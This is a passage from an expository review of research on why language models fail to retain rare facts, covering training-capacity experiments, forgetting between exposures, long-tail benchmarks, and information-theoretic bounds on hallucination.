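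Longer training hardly helped. Gu and colleagues trained the small model on 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the data. Its accuracy was still near zero after the training data had included each biography about 3,000 times. If these biographies contain about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the whole set comes to some 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits. The vocabulary table takes up much of a model this small, which leaves less room for facts, but the biographies should still have fitted.

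Gu and colleagues compare the situation to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the goods that are worth most for the space they take. A bit spent on a fact lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency *f*, as in the calculation above. A bit spent on web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls as *A* × *M*<sup>−α</sup> with capacity *M*, as scaling studies commonly find, one more bit lowers it by α*A* × *M*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. So storing a fact pays only if its frequency exceeds a threshold

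$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}} .$$

On this account, the weights that could have held Wikipedia's rarer facts instead hold patterns of web text that lower the loss more.

Gu and colleagues tested the formula. They measured how the loss on FineWeb-Edu falls with model size and found α to be about 0.283, so the formula predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the threshold. In models trained on biographies of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.152, which means that a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer.

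Removing some facts from the training text can help a model learn more facts overall, which supports the same account. With 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of their facts, even when the biographies made up 30% of the text. When Gu and colleagues discarded a random half of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, the model answered 37% of the questions about the full set. It answered 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but accuracy fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5%, because each biography had again become too rare. Discarding half of a set of Wikipedia biographies also helped in further training on real text, and at one setting the model learned four times as many facts.

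These results limit what we can infer from exposure counts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures made up for most of the damage from junk text, but here 3,000 achieved nothing. The type of filler text may explain the difference. Storing Allen-Zhu and Li's junk facts barely improved the model's predictions, whereas ordinary web text always has another useful pattern to learn.

A general test of a real model probably won't show thresholds this sharp. Facts differ in how hard they are to learn, so each kind would have its own threshold. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to blur together in varied text such as Wikipedia. The shares in most of their runs were also far higher than in practice. Wikipedia, for example, supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's training data.

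### A little learned, then forgotten

The capacity argument applies to the end result of sufficiently long training. Studies that follow individual facts through training have found a second difficulty, which is that a model partly forgets a fact between exposures.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and added 120 invented passages to the data, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, repeated either word for word or in paraphrase. After each update, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct endings of sentences about the passages.

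Each exposure to a fact raised the probability the model assigned to it, but the probability fell again as training moved on to other text. Repeated exposures added up because each one came before the gain from the last had disappeared. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. However, models that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than models that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that long training helps because it presents more facts more often, not because the model gets better at learning them.

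Exact repetition gave a larger boost than paraphrase, but the boost faded faster, so the two had about the same effect by the end of the run. Smaller batches also sped up forgetting.

Chang and colleagues use the rate of fading to estimate when the gain from the exposures would be gone. They propose a *learnability threshold*, an interval between appearances beyond which a fact's gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This would explain failures in the long tail, but it depends on an extrapolation. They describe the fading as a power law, but the line they fit is logarithmic, so each doubling of the elapsed time removes the same share of the original gain and the line eventually reaches zero. Under a true power law, the gain would approach zero without reaching it, and tiny gains could still add up. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimate.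 They also tracked only probabilities and did not test whether the models could answer questions.

Rare facts appear at long intervals during training. A fact that appears three times over V4-Pro's roughly 350,000 updates comes up, on average, less than once every 100,000 updates. Chang and colleagues' main runs lasted only about 2,000 updates. V4-Pro's much larger batches should slow the fading, but nobody has measured it over intervals this long.

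Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and found that they learned in three phases. Very early on, a model learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stayed level for a long time, no better than the best possible guessing without knowledge of individuals. It began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, because each person appeared less often when there were more of them.

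During the plateau, the attention layers were learning to carry information from the name to the place where the attribute has to appear. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this by giving a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished its plateau, which eliminated the new model's plateau. They suggest that the final model retains no facts from data used before the plateau ends.

When a few people appeared in the data far more often than the rest, models left the plateau sooner, because those few gave them enough examples to learn how to look up a name. They then learned the others more slowly. The distribution that best balanced these effects was more uneven when there were more people to learn or less time to train. Famous subjects may therefore help a model learn how to recall facts, but leave fewer exposures for obscure ones.

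Learning new facts can also make a model forget old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where facts share weights.

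Limited capacity and forgetting are hard to tell apart in Gu and colleagues' experiments. When biographies make up a smaller share of the training mix, the gap between exposures to each one also grows, and extra training doesn't shorten it, so either mechanism could keep accuracy near zero. The capacity explanation has better quantitative support because it predicted roughly how the threshold would change with model size. Both mechanisms probably operate in real training, and both make a model less likely to retain rare facts.

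### Everyday questions and random questions

How can a model that has lost most facts seem to know nearly everything? The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose there are a billion facts, and the frequency of the fact ranked *i* is proportional to 1/*i*, a pattern known as Zipf's law that roughly describes word frequencies. The second most common fact then comes up half as often as the first, and the millionth a millionth as often. Suppose also that a model keeps exactly the top 10 million facts, and that people ask about facts in proportion to their frequency. The share of questions it can answer is

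$$\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{10^7}}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{10^9}} \approx \frac{16.7}{21.3} \approx 78\% .$$

If someone instead draws questions evenly from all billion facts, the same model can answer 1% of them. The table shows the same calculation for models that keep more or fewer facts.

| Facts kept | Questions asked in proportion to frequency | Questions drawn evenly |
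|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 50% | 0.002% |
| 1 million | 68% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 78% | 1% |
| 100 million | 89% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in stored facts adds about 11 percentage points to the middle column, so a developer who tests models on everyday questions would see steady but modest progress. The right-hand column stays close to zero until the model has stored a large share of all the facts.

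The share of everyday questions covered depends on how steeply frequency falls from common facts to rare ones. If the frequency of the *i*th most common fact is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1.2</sup>, the top 10 million facts cover about 98% of everyday questions but only 1% of questions drawn evenly from all the facts. An everyday user of that model would run into a missing fact about once in 50 questions, while a local historian might run into one in almost every answer.

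The mix of topics people ask about won't exactly match the mix in the training text. People may turn to a chatbot because they couldn't easily find an answer elsewhere, which would make their questions more obscure than the text.

### Counting documents

The first large measurements of this effect date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now old. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how often the answer to a question appears in training text. Searching for exact statements is impractical because wording varies, so they searched for documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They ran name-recognition software on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

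The method is rough. In a check of 300 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, each paired with one matching document, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, accuracy closely tracked the number of matching documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 matching documents in its training text, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000.

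When fewer than five documents mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer predicted whether models answered correctly. Even a fact about someone famous can therefore be in the tail.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder by giving them to human annotators along with the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so it is unlikely that those questions were badly worded or confusing. The test did not measure how hard the facts are to memorise.

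A retraining experiment did more to separate cause from correlation. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did poorly on questions that originally had few.

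This is good but not conclusive evidence that the documents themselves produce the knowledge. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and accuracy on rare questions was already too low to fall much. Training a third model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed would have made the comparison cleaner.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare questions. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to reach a competitive score, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM. The estimate assumes that only size changes, but developers have since changed both their data and their training methods.

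### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Companies rarely publish their training text, so later studies used other data to estimate how often a subject appears in it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used monthly views of Wikipedia pages. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, many of them about obscure subjects. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation.

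Larger models did better overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Even these scores overstate what the models had stored, because models can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and "red" is a fair guess for the colour of almost anything. Models often answered questions about countries correctly, and popularity made hardly any difference, whereas accuracy on questions about directors rose clearly with popularity.

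Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can recall facts about less popular subjects, but that no practical model size would reach the long tail. Gu and colleagues later tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families on the same questions. For each model, they found the popularity threshold above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. Within each family, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, as their theory predicts, though the rate differed between families. The two findings are compatible because the threshold can fall steadily and still leave most obscure subjects below it.

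Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, showed how many subjects are obscure. They ranked entities by popularity, using measures such as the number of votes on the film site IMDb, and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total. The 767 most popular films and other titles received a third of all votes, and the next 4,113 received another third. The remaining 7.5 million, or 99.94%, shared the rest.

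The test has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic life and general knowledge, split equally among the three groups. Models were told to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. GPT-4 got the following percentages right.

| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Academic life | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
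| All | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |

The overall decline fits the frequency account, but the scores in the first column are low. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 scored only 46%. This is probably partly because many facts about popular entities are rarely written about. The test includes 393 kinds of general-knowledge question, and one question asks for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. Plenty of web pages mention Trinity, but few of them say that its sister college is Churchill College, Cambridge. GPT-4 answered Balliol, another Oxford college.

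A better-known fact can also displace a rarer one. GPT-4 was asked who wrote the book *Choke*, published in 1996. It named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with that title, but the correct answer was Stuart Woods.

### Who and what is in the tail

A subject can matter a great deal to the people concerned and still be rare in the web text that developers collect. Badhe and colleagues sort this long tail of rare subjects into languages, cultures, specialist fields and time periods.

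Models do much worse in languages with little digital text, such as Amharic and Sepedi, partly because text is scarce and partly because developers build tokenizers mainly around common languages. These tokenizers may split a word into many fragments when its English equivalent would be one token, which makes it harder for a model to learn anything about the word. Models also have trouble with dialects and mixed-language speech. They fail on some reasoning problems in African American English that they solve in standard English, and they do worse on Indian languages written in Latin letters than in their own scripts.

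Models' accuracy varies with the culture and region a question is about, even when the question is in English. Models accurately rank holidays in the United States by popularity but do much worse with festivals in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They also tend to confuse the histories of separate indigenous peoples.

In specialist fields, models often learn the textbook material but not the details of particular cases. A model may do well on a bar exam and then invent the content of a local statute, a lower court's procedural rules or a rarely cited judgment. In medicine, models handle common conditions well, but in one study the survey cites, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases from a description of the patient's symptoms. Models are also weak on traditional crafts, because much of the knowledge was never written down or survives only in manuscripts.

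Events that happen after data collection ends are absent from the training data, so more capacity would not help a model learn them. Older history is poorly covered because there is little digital text about it, particularly for regions whose archives went online late or only in part.

The survey defines its subject broadly, and not all of these failures come from missing a fact such as the year a bridge opened. Errors with a dialect or script often come from misunderstanding the question, and diagnosing an illness from listed symptoms also takes reasoning. The examples of local law, regional festivals and late-digitised history fit the frequency account most directly.

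Adding more text of the usual kind is unlikely to change which subjects are rare. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections that different groups had built in different ways, including C4, Wikipedia and a set of pages linked from Reddit. They ranked trivia questions by the number of matching documents in each collection. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a subject that was rare in one collection was usually rare in the others.

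## How much error limited memory and rare data force

Which facts a model keeps depends largely on how often they appear in its training data. That leaves open how often the model must answer wrongly, and whether it could at least recognise its own gaps. Researchers have approached these questions by proving which errors even the best possible learner would make, since a real model under the same conditions can't do better.

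### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, divide closed-book errors into errors on facts the model never saw and errors on facts it saw but stored too coarsely. Their mathematical setting resembles a quiz with *N* questions and *K* possible answers to each. The right answers are chosen independently at random, so knowing one doesn't help with another. A learner sees the right answers to *M* questions, may keep at most *B* bits of notes, and must then answer a question drawn uniformly at random from all *N*.

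On a question it never saw, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*. On a question it did see, it has *B*/*M* bits of notes to work with on average, while a complete answer takes log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. Let δ\*(*r*) be the smallest possible share of wrong answers when the learner has *r* bits per fact. The overall error is then at least

$$c\,\delta^{*}(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K},$$

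where *c* = *M*/*N* is the *coverage*, the share of possible questions whose answers the learner has seen. The value of δ\* is the *distortion*, the share of stored facts that come back wrong.

The distortion follows from a result that Shannon published in 1959. A list of *M* random answers could be any of *K<sup>M</sup>* lists. If a share *D* of the answers may be wrong, one stored list can stand for every true list that differs from it in that many places, so the learner has fewer lists to tell apart. Counting them gives the number of bits needed per fact,

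$$R(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1),$$

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log<sub>2</sub> *D* − (1 − *D*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *D*). The term *h*(*D*) is the saving from not recording which answers are wrong, and the last term is the saving from not recording what they should have been. To find δ\*(*r*), one looks for the value of *D* at which the cost equals *r*.

Wang and colleagues work through a case with 10 possible answers, 5,000 questions and 160 bits. One answer takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the notes can hold 48 answers exactly. If the learner has seen 500 answers, it has only 0.32 bits for each, and the formula gives a distortion of 0.653. At least 65% of the answers that it has seen therefore come back wrong. The error over all 5,000 questions is at least

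$$0.1 \times 0.653 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.875,$$

and most of it comes from the 4,500 questions that the learner never saw.

Even an error rate of 65% is hard to achieve. A learner that stores 48 answers and guesses the other 452 gets 81% of the seen questions wrong. To reach 65%, it would need something like a fixed catalogue of 2<sup>160</sup> random answer sheets, from which it would pick the sheet that best matches the 500 answers and store only that sheet's number. The best sheet would be right about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for a typical one. Nothing suggests that language models store facts this efficiently, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they do.

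The table shows the lowest possible error rates as the learner sees more answers while its memory stays at 160 bits.

| Answers seen | Bits per answer | Seen questions wrong | All questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As a learner sees more facts with the same memory, each seen fact becomes less reliable, but the total error still falls. More data need not hurt an ideal learner, which could ignore the extra facts. More memory also reduces error. After seeing 1,000 answers, a learner gets at least 53% of them wrong with 640 bits of memory, and at least about 10% wrong with 2,560 bits.

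Rules that connect facts also reduce error. A bridge's opening year determines its age, its decade and whether it is older than another bridge. If each of 250 seen facts answers ten questions in this way, 160 bits of memory allow an overall error of 72% instead of 88%.

The bound treats every question as equally likely. In ordinary use, some facts matter far more than others, and a good learner would use its memory for those, as in Pan and colleagues' account of the frequency cutoff.

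### Injecting facts into Qwen3 and DeepSeek models

To look for these effects in real models, Wang and colleagues invented facts that link a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They taught these facts to already trained models by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The adapter's *rank* determines how many extra weights it has. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. The table shows the percentage of questions about these facts that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered incorrectly.

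| Facts injected | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

Errors rise with the number of facts, but with larger adapters the rise begins at a higher number of facts. Other models behaved similarly. With 8,192 facts and rank 16, the error rate was 29% for Qwen3-32B, 33% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and 43% for a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model.

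The DeepSeek-trained model stayed close to 90% on names that Wang and colleagues had not injected, so the two kinds of error are easy to tell apart in this experiment. With only 512 facts, the model got 3.5% of the direct questions wrong, but 15% of the paraphrased ones and 19% of those that expressed the relation differently.

These results move in the direction the theory predicts, but rank is only a proxy for memory. Wang and colleagues warn against equating it with the bit budget *B*, and their results support that warning. The rank-4 adapter's score on 2,048 facts is what it would get by storing about 1,780 of them and guessing the rest. The same calculation gives about 1,780 for 8,192 facts, as expected if memory were fixed, but only about 500 for 28,672 facts. The figure also falls between the last two rows for rank 16, from about 4,700 to 1,200, and for rank 64, from about 7,200 to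 6,000.

An adapter that can hold 1,780 facts should still be able to hold that many when it is trained on more. The later losses probably come from facts interfering with one another during training, as when training on new biographies erased old ones in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Training was also short. Qwen3-8B was trained on each fact 20 times (two sentences over ten passes), while the capacity experiments needed 100 to 1,000 exposures.

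Connections between facts reduced errors less than the theory predicts. When 8,192 questions rested on 820 independent facts, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% when every question had its own independent answer. But 28,672 questions that rested on 2,868 independent facts had an error rate of 56%, even though the theory predicts that they should be easier to store than 8,192 independent facts. The theory assumes that the learner already knows the rules that connect the facts, whereas Lu and colleagues found that models often store a derived fact separately.

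### The price of recognising a gap

Wang and colleagues' quiz gives the learner a list of the questions it has studied, without counting the list toward its memory. Specifying 500 questions out of 5,000 would take about 2,340 bits, nearly 15 times as many as the notes themselves. Wang and colleagues offer a stricter version of their bound that subtracts these bits. That version seems too strict for a learner that has to answer every question, since it can read an answer off its chosen sheet without a record of which questions it studied. The list becomes important once the learner may answer "I don't know", because it must then distinguish the questions it has studied from those it hasn't.

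Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory this takes and what errors result when there is too little. They compare a language model to a *Bloom filter*, a data structure from 1970 that checks whether an item is on a list without storing the list. A web browser could use one to check addresses against a list of dangerous sites. The filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. To add an address, the software uses several hash functions to turn its text into effectively random positions in the row, then sets the bits there to one. To check an address, it computes the positions the same way and reports that the address is on the list if all the bits there are one.

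Every address on the list passes this check. Most other addresses hit at least one zero, but a few pass because all of their bits happen to have been set by listed addresses. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a listed item but sometimes accepts an unlisted one. Using more bits per item makes these false acceptances rarer.

In Guo and Li's version, the items are plausible claims, such as "this bridge opened in 1931", and a small random subset of them is true. Training stores information about the true claims in the weights. Given any claim, the model returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. Guo and Li limit the model's memory but otherwise make the task as easy as they can. The training data contain no errors, the model trains as well as possible, and the world is *closed*, which means that every claim outside the stored set counts as false.

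Their general theorem covers the limit in which facts are a vanishing share of all plausible claims. If *μ*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) is the share of facts that get confidence *x* and *μ*<sub>N</sub>(*x*) is the share of false claims that get it, the minimum memory per fact is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_F \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_F(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_F(x)}{\mu_N(x)} .$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when facts and false claims have the same distribution of scores, and large when facts get scores that false claims rarely get. Making facts stand out more from false claims takes more memory.

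Guo and Li then look for the scores that need the least memory at a given level of *log loss*. This penalty is −ln *x* when the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) when it is false, so confident errors cost the most. There is exactly one best solution. All facts get the same high confidence, *x*\*. A share *q* of the false claims gets exactly *x*\* as well, and the remaining false claims get zero. The formula above then reduces to

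$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per fact.}$$

With 2 bits of memory per fact, a model assigns 25% of false claims the same confidence as the facts. Each additional bit halves that share, so with 10 bits it is one in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

The logarithm can be derived from a numbered list of random tests, each of which accepts a randomly chosen share *q* of all claims. A given test accepts all *n* facts with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*, so finding one that does means searching about (1/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup> tests. Writing down that test's number takes *n* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits, however many claims there are. Rejecting every false claim would instead require storing the exact list of facts. For 10,000 facts among 10 trillion claims, that takes about 31 bits per fact, and the number of bits per fact grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows.

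When a model is short of memory, the best solution gives a confidence of zero to every false claim that the model can tell apart from the facts. A false claim saves memory only if it gets the same score as the facts, so hedging with a confidence of 0.5 would add to the loss without saving any memory.

The shared confidence can be accurate. Suppose training presents facts and false claims equally often and the model has 2 bits per fact. Then 25 false claims sit at *x*\* for every 100 facts, and the loss is lowest when *x*\* is 100/125, or 80%. Claims with a confidence of 80% are therefore true 80% of the time on that mixture, but less often wherever false claims are more common than in training.

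### Why a confidence threshold doesn't help

With the scores in Guo and Li's solution, a developer can't remove the errors by letting the model assert only claims above some confidence, say 90%. The accepted false claims have exactly the same score as the facts, so any threshold that lets a fact through also lets all of those false claims through. No procedure that uses only the score can separate them. A system that can look things up avoids this limit because retrieval adds memory outside the weights.

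Training for a different balance of errors does help, though. Guo and Li also consider models that only accept or reject each claim. If a model rejects a share *a* of the facts and accepts a share *b* of the false claims, the minimum memory per fact is

$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b} .$$

With 2 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact also accepts 25% of false claims. If it rejects half the facts, the formula allows it to accept as few as 1.6% of false claims. Guo and Li's main result, that the best strategy under limited memory is to hallucinate rather than forget, therefore depends on scoring the model by log loss. A user who minds false statements much more than missing ones would prefer the forgetful model. Even that model will accept some false claims unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory.

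The theorem implies that a model with enough memory to recall the facts it stored may not reliably recognize niche questions about facts it never stored. In the earlier example of a bridge with 128 plausible opening years, 7 bits per fact are enough to pick out the right year if the bridge was in the training text. But each false year passes with probability 1/128, so for a bridge that isn't among the stored facts, the chance that at least one of the 128 years passes is about 63%, if the years pass independently. With 10 bits per fact, that chance falls to 12%.

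### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on data without patterns. They drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, called them facts, and trained small transformers to distinguish them from all other strings of that length. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step included all the facts and an equal number of fresh random strings labelled false. After 30,000 steps, Guo and Li compared the confidence scores of the facts with those of 200,000 random strings.

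Most false strings scored near zero, but a visible group scored as high as the facts, most clearly when the facts' scores were tightly bunched. In the models with one parameter per fact, separating the two sets of scores took about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. These models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, about what Allen-Zhu and Li measured with invented biographies.

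When Guo and Li gave the facts more weight in training, the models recognised them more confidently but also accepted many more false strings. When they gave the facts less weight, the scores of both groups spread out. The theory doesn't predict this spread, which Guo and Li attribute to the network's design. A threshold could then remove some of the errors, so the exact tie in scores between facts and false claims is an ideal that real training only approaches.

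The result also depends on facts being rare among plausible claims. When 0.3% or 3% of the strings were facts, Guo and Li's models used 12% to 20% more information than the minimum. When 30% were facts, the models used 40% to 45% more, although the pattern of scores looked much the same.

A second set of tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, with LoRA adapters. One test used 10,000 random 13-digit numbers as facts, and another used 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Guo and Li made false ISBNs by keeping the first four digits of real ones, randomising the next eight and recalculating the final check digit. Across twelve runs, the scores required 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, and real ISBNs did no better than random numbers.

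Guo and Li infer that knowledge from pretraining doesn't noticeably change the trade-off between memory and error. The ISBN test is weak evidence for this because the false numbers shared the most obvious regularities of the real ones. A model that knew which prefixes occur couldn't have used that knowledge to reject the false numbers. Facts about people or places, by contrast, often come with clues that make some false claims easy to rule out.

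The adapters stored far less information per trainable parameter than the small transformers did. At rank 4 they stored about 0.17 bits per parameter, or 35,000 bits in all, and at rank 2 about 0.27 bits, or 28,000 in all. Halving the adapter's size therefore reduced the stored information by only about a fifth, which is another reason not to treat rank as a measure of memory. The 8,192 digits that Wang and colleagues' rank-4 adapter mostly failed to learn contain only 27,000 bits, and that adapter belonged to a model four times as large. Guo and Li required only yes-or-no judgements and made 80 passes through their facts, so the number of passes may explain part of the difference.

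### Facts that appear once

Unlimited memory would remove the errors in Guo and Li's closed world and the errors Wang and colleagues describe on facts the learner has seen. An older paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), shows that some errors would remain. It proves a lower limit on false statements for any learning method, even one that remembers its training text perfectly.

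They consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch, where and on which day. In their simplified world, each training document contains at most one such claim, all training claims are true, and the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. The trained model then writes documents without a prompt.

The argument starts with the share of facts that the training text misses, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate. If we remove a random document from the collection, the rest will lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. So the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents *n*, estimates the probability that the next document will contain a new fact. If 200,000 facts appear exactly once in a million documents that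 each state a fact, about 20% of further documents will state facts that the training text doesn't contain.

The second step uses *calibration* in a special sense. A model is calibrated if, for every group of claims it generates with the same probability, that probability equals the claims' average frequency in natural text. In the example, about 20% of the statements in natural text are facts missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to generate claims it hasn't seen roughly 20% of the time. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of these claims are false.

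With at least 99% probability, the share of generated statements that are false is at least

$$\frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{true claims}}{\text{false claims}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Miscalibration is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If there are a million plausible false claims for every true one, the last two terms in the example come to less than one percentage point. A calibrated model would then make false statements at least 19% of the time.

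A model that only repeats facts from its training text never makes these errors, but its miscalibration is about 20%, which cancels the first term. Kalai and Vempala therefore reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They expect further training after pretraining to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration, and point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 became less calibrated after such training. However, OpenAI measured this on a multiple-choice exam, which tests a different kind of calibration.

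*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that a model hallucinates less when training deliberately makes it miscalibrated by concentrating probability on facts it has learned well. The paper also notes that miscalibration is hard to measure in practice because it depends on the true frequencies of facts, which are often unknown.

Facts that appear at least twice add nothing to the bound. Kalai and Vempala give the example of chatbots inventing scholarly references, a well-known failure. Most real articles appear in several places, including their authors' web pages and publication indexes, so rarity alone doesn't explain the invented titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. The bound also doesn't apply to arithmetic and other questions that a general rule can settle.

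Kalai and Vempala note that in collections with a long tail, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. But the seen-once share in the bound is a fraction of documents rather than entities, so it can shrink as the collection grows. This happens in Pan and colleagues' model of text, where new facts become rarer. Developers also remove duplicate pages from real training text, which raises the share.

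The proof also needs unseen claims to be about equally likely. People who eat the same lunch every day break this condition, because a model can correctly predict their lunches. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions for less regular facts. *Innovation* (2026) examines a version that assumes unseen claims are equally likely to be true but lets true ones differ in frequency. Its error term grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound guarantees nothing. The paper derives additional lower bounds for such cases, which might otherwise suggest that enough text would avoid hallucination.

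Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang returned to the subject in 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they also blame scoring rules that reward guessing. Guo and Li describe both papers as connecting generation to judgement. On this view, writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because the rate at which a calibrated model generates false statements has a lower limit set by the error rate of a classifier, derived from the model, that sorts true statements from false ones.

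### Random facts, closed worlds and yes-or-no tasks

The three results explain different failures, and different changes would remove them.

| | Wang and colleagues | Guo and Li | Kalai and Vempala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors explained | Wrong answers about seen and unseen facts | False claims with the same confidence as facts | False statements about facts missing from the training text |
| Would unlimited memory remove them? | Only for seen facts | Yes | No |
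| Would seeing every fact repeatedly remove them? | Only for unseen facts | No | Yes |
| Can the model decline to answer? | Not in the main bound | Yes | Yes, at the cost of calibration |

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a minor bridge. If the year appears nowhere in the training text, Kalai and Vempala's argument applies, and a larger model wouldn't help. If the year appears on three web pages, their argument doesn't apply, and the model may have stored the year too coarsely or not at all. In both cases, Guo and Li's theorem is relevant to whether the model could have detected the error. None of these results gives an error rate for a commercial chatbot, because outsiders don't know how much memory it has left for rare facts or how many facts its training text states only once.

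A yes-or-no task also leaves out most of what a chatbot does. Guo and Li's model judges claims it is given, and their *q* is a share of all false claims. A user who asks when a bridge opened supplies no claim, so the model has to produce one, and the most likely years come up first. The error rate then depends on whether the model accepts those particular years as true. Ordinary training text also rarely labels a claim as false, whereas the experiments supplied as many labelled falsehoods as facts.

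A real model might also need less memory to detect gaps in its knowledge than the theorem requires for random claims. Checking once whether a bridge's name is familiar could cover its year, length and architect, so the model wouldn't need separate memory for each. This fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing, as with the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford.

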